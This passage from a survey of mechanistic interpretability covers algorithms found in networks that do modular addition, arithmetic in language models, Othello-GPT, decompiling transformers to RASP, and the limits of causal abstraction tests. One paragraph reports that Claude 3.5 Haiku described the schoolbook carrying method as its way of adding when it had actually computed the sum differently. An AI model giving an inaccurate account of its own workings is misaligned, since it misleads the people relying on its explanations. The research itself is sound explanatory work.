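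Its tentative answer is to reverse the order and look for parts of the network that training selects together, and call those a circuit. The circuit's boundary then wouldn't depend on one prompt or on a pruning threshold, but the method might still group unrelated parts. Features for French grammar and for French place names would both become useful if the training data contained more French, so they could strengthen together while doing different jobs. Researchers would have to vary the training data to separate them, which is expensive for a large model and impossible for anyone who has only the finished weights.

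## Do circuits add up to algorithms?

A circuit shows which units produced an answer. An algorithm is a procedure that covers every input of a certain kind and can be stated without naming the units that carry it out. Most research on getting from circuits to algorithms is about addition, which has a clear right answer and many possible methods. Researchers have studied it both in networks small enough to analyze completely and in large language models.

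### Addition on a circle

The small networks learn addition modulo p, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

One method turns the numbers into angles. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. These two angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the sum lands on the angle of 1, the remainder when 3 + 5 is divided by 7.

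A network can represent a point on the circle by its cosine and sine. Let w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is called the frequency. With k = 1 neighbouring numbers are one step apart on the circle, with k = 2 they are two steps apart, and so on. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

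For 3 and 5, with k = 1, the first line is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees. The network then has to score every possible answer c. Another identity does this:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

Since cos wc and sin wc are fixed for each c, they can sit in the network's output weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Adding up several frequencies gives

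score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. Using both frequencies raises that lead to 1.60, because answers that are neighbours on one circle are further apart on the other. Additional frequencies matter more when p is larger. With p = 113, frequency 1 alone would give a lead of about 0.0015.

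Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a transformer with a single network layer. They had trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers modulo 113, without giving it any information about circles. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula above, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. The frequencies a network ends up using depend on its random starting weights, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). Someone who only wants to know the algorithm can ignore which frequencies the network uses.

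Knowing the algorithm also helped explain how the network learned. It memorised its training pairs quickly but got most other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies and showed that the circular method had been growing steadily long before the jump, which accuracy alone did not reveal. The jump came while training was removing what the network had memorised.

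### A second algorithm for the same sums

The trigonometric method, now called the Clock, multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention makes such products possible because the attention shares depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar network on addition modulo 59 but fixed its attention shares, so that it could only add the two numbers' vectors before the MLP block. The network still placed the numbers on circles and learned modular addition.

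The average of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, though possibly pointing the wrong way. Doubling the angle gives the right one in either case, since a half turn becomes a full turn. An MLP block can do this approximately without multiplying a and b together. Zhong and colleagues named the method the Pizza because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. Its score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

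|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

This factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre and its direction is hard to read. For example, 2 + 6 modulo 7 also gives 1, but at frequency 1 the factor is only 0.22, which shrinks the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 0.08. At frequency 2 the same two numbers are close together, and using both circles raises the lead to 0.76.

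The trained network showed the same pattern. With only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, failing at particular differences between a and b. With three, it got 91.4% right. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%, even though this network wasn't using the Clock. That is high enough that a researcher who had considered only the Clock might have accepted it.

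Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention shares could depend on the input. Networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other, and many ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Some used neither algorithm and didn't even arrange the numbers in circles. So even for a very small network, knowing what function it computes isn't enough to tell which algorithm it uses.

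### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which concerns recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers meet each condition, but only 10 meets both. The theorem guarantees a single answer because 91 is 7 × 13 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

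A prime such as 7 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so a network can't apply the theorem exactly, but it can do something similar. In the table for 3 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives positive scores to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call groups like these approximate cosets, and the method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer down to neighbouring numbers on its circle, and the network picks the answer that fits them all. The Clock and the Pizza both do this and differ only in how they calculate the groups.

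This description is abstract, but it makes predictions that a network could fail. The number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of p, and it did so over a wide range of values, in both transformers and simpler networks made of MLP blocks. Each neuron in the first network layer should follow a wave of a single frequency, and nearly all did. When the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves, accuracy usually stayed at 100%, although transformers' later layers needed a more complicated formula. With p = 66, the networks more often learned frequencies that divide 66, for which the groups are exact. It remains unexplained why simple networks with a single hidden layer learn about p/2 frequencies, while adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own number vectors, reduces this to a handful.

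McCracken and colleagues compare their account to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph by visiting all the neighbours of a point before going further. Programmers can implement the same search with different data structures and get very different machine code. Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes, and the right amount depends on the question. The abstract description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger p. To predict which sums the network will get wrong, a researcher has to know whether it runs the Clock or the Pizza, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite pairs. There are therefore at least two useful descriptions between the circuit and the function, where Marr had a single level for the algorithm.

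The right description may also use variables other than the obvious ones. An earlier study of transformers that multiply modulo p found that they use all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Clock to this case using discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can multiply by adding the exponents on a circle, but this is hard to see when the numbers are in their usual order.

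### Helices and heuristics in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the activations for a number fitted a shape the paper calls a generalised helix. It combines a straight line, which tracks the number's size, with four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The period-10 circle encodes the last digit, and the period-2 circle encodes whether the number is odd or even. Nine values are enough to specify a position on the helix.

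To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed a in the prompt and patched in either the original activation for a or its nine-value helix approximation. In GPT-J, at the most effective layer, the full activation raised the right answer's score by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary also using nine values. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary, so it isn't a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

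The proposed algorithm for GPT-J is a version of the Clock. Attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could show the inputs and outputs of the middle step, but they could not isolate the calculation that connects them. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities, and add that the Clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

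A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had examined two of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and concluded that there was no such algorithm. In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most arithmetic. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others depended on whether a number was even, or on its remainder after some division. On a problem such as 226 − 68, many neurons each raised the right answer's score a little. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule.

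They tested this by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy more on the problems that the rule covered than on others. Even on the covered problems, accuracy fell only from 95% to 66% on average, because other rules still supported the answer. Switching off neurons from several of a problem's rules at once lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that did not apply to it. The model's mistakes were harder to explain. Problems it got wrong had more applicable rules than those it got right, but together the rules gave the right answer slightly less support. Nikankin and colleagues admit that they chose the types of rule themselves, so the categories may reflect how people think about numbers.

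The two accounts partly describe the same neurons, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic, but it also marks one point on the period-10 circle. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 is like a wide section of a circle with a longer period. The researchers disagree about whether these heuristics form an organised whole.

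Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows how a few rules can work together. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model added 36 and 59 and found two paths. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and got a rough sum near 92. The other added only the last digits, 6 and 9, and got a last digit of 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. If this were the whole method, the two rules together would reliably give the right answer as long as the rough estimate was off by less than five, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart.

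The feature that adds the last digits 6 and 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The model seems to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped this feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9", but also feed into the multiplication that gives 27. The model can use the result of an addition as an intermediate step, somewhat as a program uses the result of a subroutine.

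When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but Haiku had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learns to add in a different way. Asking a model how it computes therefore can't replace examining its internals.

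### The board inside an Othello network

Researchers had a similar dispute about a network that plays Othello. In this game, each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99% of the moves it predicted were legal. The network could have learned which moves tend to follow which, or it could have been keeping track of the board.

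*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence that a network trained to predict Othello moves represents the board. Li and colleagues trained classifiers that could read the state of every square from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. But their classifiers were nonlinear, so the classifiers themselves might have computed the board from simpler information. Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear classifier was enough if it labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. These labels make sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because the same rule for legal moves then works on every turn. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven other language models on the game and found similar board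 features in them.

In a 2024 post, jylin and colleagues reported that Othello-GPT, too, had learned a bag of heuristics. This is compatible with the evidence that the network represents the board. In the usual account, the network first updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. Either step could consist of many small rules. Small rules could even do the second step perfectly. A legal move requires an empty square, a direction, and a line of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own. There are only 960 such patterns on the whole board, so the network could have one reliable rule for each.

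### When is a collection of rules an algorithm?

Every trained network is an algorithm in the broadest sense, since it follows a fixed procedure. It is more useful to ask whether a short description predicts what the network will do on untested inputs. The schoolbook method of addition is mostly a table of remembered facts, the hundred sums of two single digits. It works for numbers of any length because one more rule, carrying, combines those facts. A bag of heuristics in a language model could be an algorithm in the same way if an equally simple rule governed how the heuristics combine.

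Later work has found more organisation than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the different digit positions of an answer, across a range of models, and presents this as evidence of structured calculation. The most detailed result is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. It does not use a twelve-hour version of the Clock, even though it represents the months in a circle.

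They showed this by patching. When they moved the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and when they moved the result of the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer "14". Addition, months, weekdays and hours all used the same mechanism. Its core was 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP block. These neurons fell into groups whose activity repeated every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Within each group, the neurons' outputs added up to an arrow pointing to the sum's position on the group's circle.

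Switching off those 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP block instead cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons together follow a rule that a person can write down, although many of them look like heuristics when examined individually. For example, one is active only when an even number and an odd number give an odd sum.

The description also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "What month is twenty months after October?" In 63% of the month questions it got wrong, patching showed that it had reached the correct sum (30 in this example) but then made an error converting the sum into a month. Nikankin and colleagues' account had no comparable way to identify which step had failed.

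Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how the model converts sums into months. To change the answers by editing the circles alone, they had to exaggerate the edit tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry the sum. For at least one of the three kinds of question, patching in a result from ordinary addition gave the predicted answer only about 40% of the time.

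*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this justifies some trust in the model's answers to new problems, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output. These conditions are hard to check. For addition in language models, researchers have linked an algorithm to its neurons, but they can't yet ignore the neurons, because they have no complete list of the cases in which the algorithm fails.

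### Reading programs out of transformers

All the algorithms so far came from people who studied a network and had a good idea. A more systematic approach is to translate the network into a programming language and simplify the result. In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a language designed for this purpose. Its instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" chooses which positions to look at and "aggregate" combines what is there, as an attention head does. A third kind of instruction transforms each position separately, as an MLP block does.

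In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the whole network into a program. The program has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network, so its variables refer to tokens and positions instead of unexplained activations. If the network's rescaling steps can be replaced by fixed linear ones, the program gives exactly the same outputs as the network. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which makes the program too long to read. The program for a four-layer network that had learned to find the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines.

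They then delete everything that makes little difference to the output and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "choose the positions where the tokens match". The sixteen million lines shrank to three, which amount to this:

```
counts = average of the tokens at all positions
scores = counts
answer = probabilities computed from scores
```

For the string "abbcb", the relative counts are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c, so the program picks b. The method extracted an equivalent three-line program from a network with one layer instead of four. It also recovered the two steps of an induction head, without anyone having to look for them, from a network trained to copy strings with no repeated characters.

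Such a program is more general than a circuit. In the copying task, the relevant earlier character can be anywhere, so a circuit diagram must include connections from every position, and a longer string requires a new diagram. The program's instruction, "find the position whose previous character matches this one", works for strings of any length.

The method worked only on networks that could handle longer strings than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings shorter than 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. Networks learned to handle the longer strings in eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and the researchers could extract programs for those eight but not for the other three. In a second set of tasks, which involved recognising patterns such as correctly nested brackets, they extracted programs for nine of the fourteen tasks on which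 networks generalised and none of the three on which networks did not. A network that works only on familiar lengths may have no short program to find. This fits the grokking result, where the network handled new sums only after it had built a general method.

The standard of success is rather low for a claim about an algorithm. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches all of the network's predictions on at least 90% of test strings. Mismatches on the remaining strings might be random slips or a systematic exception that the program leaves out.

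Some researchers avoid the translation problem by restricting what the network can learn. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one method, in which training can use only weights that correspond to a valid RASP program. The trained network is guaranteed to be readable as a program, but the method doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

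Nobody has yet extracted a program of this kind from a large language model. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but that it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are one candidate, and the adder that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama could be another. To extract the adder, the method would have to find where it begins and ends among billions of weights that do other things.

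## What would show that a higher-level description is true of a network?

Feucht and colleagues tested their account of Llama's arithmetic by moving a sum from one question into another and checking that the answer changed as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of test into a general definition.

Causal abstraction is a relation between a network and a simpler model, such as an algorithm. Suppose a researcher changes an activation, lets the network finish, and translates the resulting state into the algorithm's variables. The result must be the same as if the researcher had translated the change first and then made it in the algorithm. In symbols,

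τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, τ translates network states into algorithm states, and ω translates interventions. This is the equation for a correct compiler with interventions added, and it must hold for every intervention that ω can translate.

The translation usually discards detail. It can ignore some neurons, treat a group of neurons as a single variable, and treat many different activations of that group as the same value. Geiger and colleagues show that these three operations are enough to build any map that assigns a separate group of neurons to each of an algorithm's variables.

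### Swapping a number inside an adder

A researcher might suspect that a network that adds three numbers first adds two of them, stores the result in a particular group of neurons, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher can run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the group's activations, and insert them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right and the stored result is the sum of the first two numbers, the group now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of its usual 6.

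Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It is activation patching in which the result is compared with an algorithm's prediction. The inserted activations come from a real input, so researchers don't have to guess which pattern of activations represents 9.

An output of 12 doesn't show which sum the group holds. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three larger than the matching number in (1, 2, 3), so a group that held the sum of any two inputs would give 12. Taking the activations from (4, 6, 9) instead would give a different output for each pair.

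| What the neurons hold | Output with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activations from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| First + second | 12 | 13 |
| Second + third | 12 | 16 |
| First + third | 12 | 15 |
| First only | 9 | 9 |
| All three added up | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If they match after 90 of 100 swaps, the score is 0.9.

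In a very small network, researchers can test every swap of intermediate results between inputs. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose one input to alter and two to supply the intermediate results. The network and the algorithm gave the same answer on every permitted swap. In a language model, researchers can test only a sample of swaps, and they can't tell from a score of 0.9 which swaps would fail.

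### Learning where a variable is

Training seldom puts an intermediate result in its own group of neurons. In a network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the variables.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns such rotations, called distributed alignment search. The researcher first decides how many rotated coordinates the variable should have. The method then copies those coordinates from one run into another, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish. This replaces the activation vector h with

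h′ = h + PPᵀ(h* − h)

where h* is the vector from the other input and the columns of P are the directions assigned to the variable. Training adjusts P until the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many directions the variable needs.

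Even a perfect match can mislead. The original experiments found perfect matches for equality and for lexical entailment, which is the relation between "puppy" and "dog", since every puppy is a dog. Closer inspection showed that the entailment representation, unlike the equality representation, could be split into representations of the two words. The perfect score for entailment had therefore not shown that the network reduced the two words to a single yes-or-no value.

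The method also optimizes P for the same measure that researchers then report as evidence. Adjusting only a rotation limits the method's ability to produce spurious matches, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, the definition is nearly empty. Their argument has these premises:

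1. A network implements an algorithm if some map between their states makes the results of interventions match.
2. The map can be as complicated as one likes, as long as it is reversible and works within one network layer at a time.
3. The activations at every network layer still determine which input the network received, and the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
4. At every network layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
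5. The network solves the task, and it has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

It follows that the network implements every algorithm for that task.

For example, a network might have memorised the answer for every three numbers. By premise 3, a complicated enough map can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from the activations, compute 1 + 2 itself, and use the result as "the intermediate sum". To replace that sum with 9, the map needs a pattern of activations from which the rest of the network will output 9 + 3 = 12, and premise 4 guarantees that one exists. Every swap then succeeds, although the network never added the first two numbers.

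Premises 3 to 5 are hard to reject for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that premise 3 almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if rounding is ignored. Premise 4 can fail in theory, but in practice models seem able to produce all their possible outputs. The remaining option is to reject the assumption that the map can be unlimited.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They used a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two larger sizes learn the task,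 but the algorithm matched all four perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random.

This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has no procedure for picking out "Juana", so the map must have supplied it. On hierarchical equality, a flexible map also reached over 80% on an untrained network, but it stayed near 50% for an algorithm that just carries the first object forward, apparently because it was still not flexible enough.

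Philosophers had a similar dispute long before. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that a rock implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. A rock's physical condition changes from moment to moment. If we label its condition at noon "A", a second later "B" and a second after that "A" again, the rock has matched an automaton that runs A, B, A. David Chalmers replied that such labels cover only what actually happened. A real implementation would also have behaved correctly if it had been in other states, and each component of the automaton's state must correspond to its own part of the physical system.

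Causal abstraction meets both of Chalmers's demands, because it uses interventions and gives each variable its own part of the translated network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) therefore regard the new theorem as an even stronger argument than Putnam's. They accept its conclusion, arguing that the network does implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since the map would let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they hold that a claim of this kind can be true without explaining anything.

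That position makes the weakest claim about levels too easy to satisfy. If every algorithm that gives the right answers counts as a true description of a network, we learn nothing about a particular network from knowing that such a description exists. The stronger claims about levels need further tests.

### Several explanations that all pass

Unwanted matches can also come from sources other than complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained small networks on logic gates and counted every explanation that passed the usual tests. One gate was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

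The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. In it, 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, all consistent with their activations. The researchers also searched the network for two candidate algorithms. Both fitted with a perfect interchange score, in 159 places altogether. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

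Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more gates at once, up to four, reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network idle. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, even though language gives researchers far more cases to test than XOR, which is easy to fit because it has only four possible inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that, in general, the number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some with few parts in common are bound to produce nearly the same output.

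*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models to measure how often alternative circuits occur. They were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

How much this matters depends on whether the alternatives do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concludes that its structurally different circuits implement identical functions, which would make them like adders built from different gates. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found through different but equally defensible choices of analysis were not functionally interchangeable, so two careful researchers could give conflicting accounts of the same model.

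Further interventions can remove some of the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) describes a model with two internal parts, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either part is 1. A alone reproduces the model's behaviour, and so does B alone. The two circuits are equally simple, so preferring smaller circuits does not help a researcher choose between them. But if the researcher sets A to 0 while the input is 1, the full model still outputs 1 because B is still 1, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. Only the circuit with both parts passes both tests.

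### Patches that create their own effect

A learned direction can pass a swap test by activating something the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) traces this illusion to a combination of two directions. One tracks the feature but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but barely changes on real inputs.

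Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first is −1 for negative film reviews and 1 for positive ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is always 0, and its value is added to the output. Copying the whole state from a positive review into a negative one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) but leaves the output the same.

Now copy only the part that lies along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The formula for h′ gives

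(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The dormant coordinate is now 1, so the output rises by 1. A researcher could easily conclude that the diagonal represents sentiment and that the network uses it.

In this example, copying part of the state had a larger effect than copying all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that if a researcher splits a state into directions at right angles, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposing effect. In the example, copying the other diagonal would lower the output by 1, which brings the total back to 0.

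On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search typically has two to three times the effect of copying the whole state. Researchers had taken such results as a sign that the method isolates concepts well. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. In one small Qwen model, a single learned direction just before the output changed the verdict on film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire input did. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They repeated this in fourteen models.

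Defenders of the method dispute the dormant-direction account of the original example, and they add that a direction that reliably controls the output is useful in any case. This is fair if the goal is to control the model, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the model does without intervention. For that purpose, one can compare the learned patch with a copy of the whole state, which takes little compute and no training.

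### Simple maps and new inputs

An obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, usually rotations, and their own results give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even long before the model could do the task. A rotation's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

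But nobody has a principled rule for how simple a map must be. Some small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, store them in a form that no rotation can separate, so a ban on complicated maps would miss real structure. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody has yet found such a case in a pretrained large language model. Requiring simple maps also doesn't solve the other problems. The diagonal in the film example is as simple as a map can be, and the interpretations of the XOR circuits only sorted each neuron's activations into 0s and 1s. So if the patch does no more than copying the whole state would, a high score with a rotation is evidence that the algorithm is linked to the activations on the inputs tested, but it doesn't show that no other algorithm is.

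Another reply is to demand success on new inputs, which catches at least some of the invented matches. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its score was low, although the same kind of map had looked perfect when the names overlapped, because it had learned facts about particular names. New test sentences therefore have to differ from the training sentences in a way that matters to the algorithm.

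Circuits also have this problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples that define a task with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think that prediction separates explanatory algorithms from the rest. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces follows the algorithm for hierarchical equality, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows without relearning the task. They cite similar evidence from language models, where variables that researchers had located in the activations helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a familiar task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two bounds, and a variant might use Turkish lira instead of dollars. Roughly, the model succeeded when it applied its existing procedure to the new question.

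This reply comes closer than the other to testing whether the algorithm level is self-sufficient, since such a level is meant to predict new behaviour. In the price example, however, the researchers predicted failures by looking at the activations. That makes the link useful, but someone who knew only the algorithm would not have predicted the failures.

### Replacing a part with its description

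Researchers can also replace part of the network with its description. In the adder, they would delete the neurons that supposedly hold the first sum, calculate x + y separately, and feed the corresponding activations to the rest of the network. If the network still adds correctly, the later stages need nothing from those neurons except the sum. McCracken and colleagues ran this kind of test by replacing neurons with fitted waves.

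The replacement test is more direct than a swap because the original part no longer contributes to the output. But another part may do the same job. In the model with two copies of the input, a researcher could replace A with a constant 0, which is a plainly wrong description, and the output would still be right. The test is convincing only if the model fails when the researcher removes the part without replacing it.

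The researcher also has to decide what to do with the activations that the description leaves out. Two options are to set them to zero or to replace them with activations from other inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that these two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

When replacing a part with its description works, it supports a strong kind of link between the two, because the description performs the part's function. If researchers could replace every part at once and the result still behaved like the model, they would also have good evidence for self-sufficiency, at least on average, though an average can hide rare failures.

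### How much does the explanation shorten a proof?

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) assume that the unexplained parts of a network take whatever values do the most damage, so they don't have to choose a replacement for those parts. If the model would still be right under that assumption, they have proved that its actual answer is right. They judge an explanation by how much it shortens the proof and how much accuracy it can guarantee.

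In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP block, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to.

One can prove a model's accuracy without using any of this by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or nearly 17 million. A shorter proof uses the way the attention head combines its inputs. For example, if the model answers 40 on every list that contains only 40, a final 3 and one of the numbers 10 and 25, it must also answer 40 on the list 10, 40, 25, 3. This reduces the number of cases from roughly 64⁴ to 64³. Still shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number.

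| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
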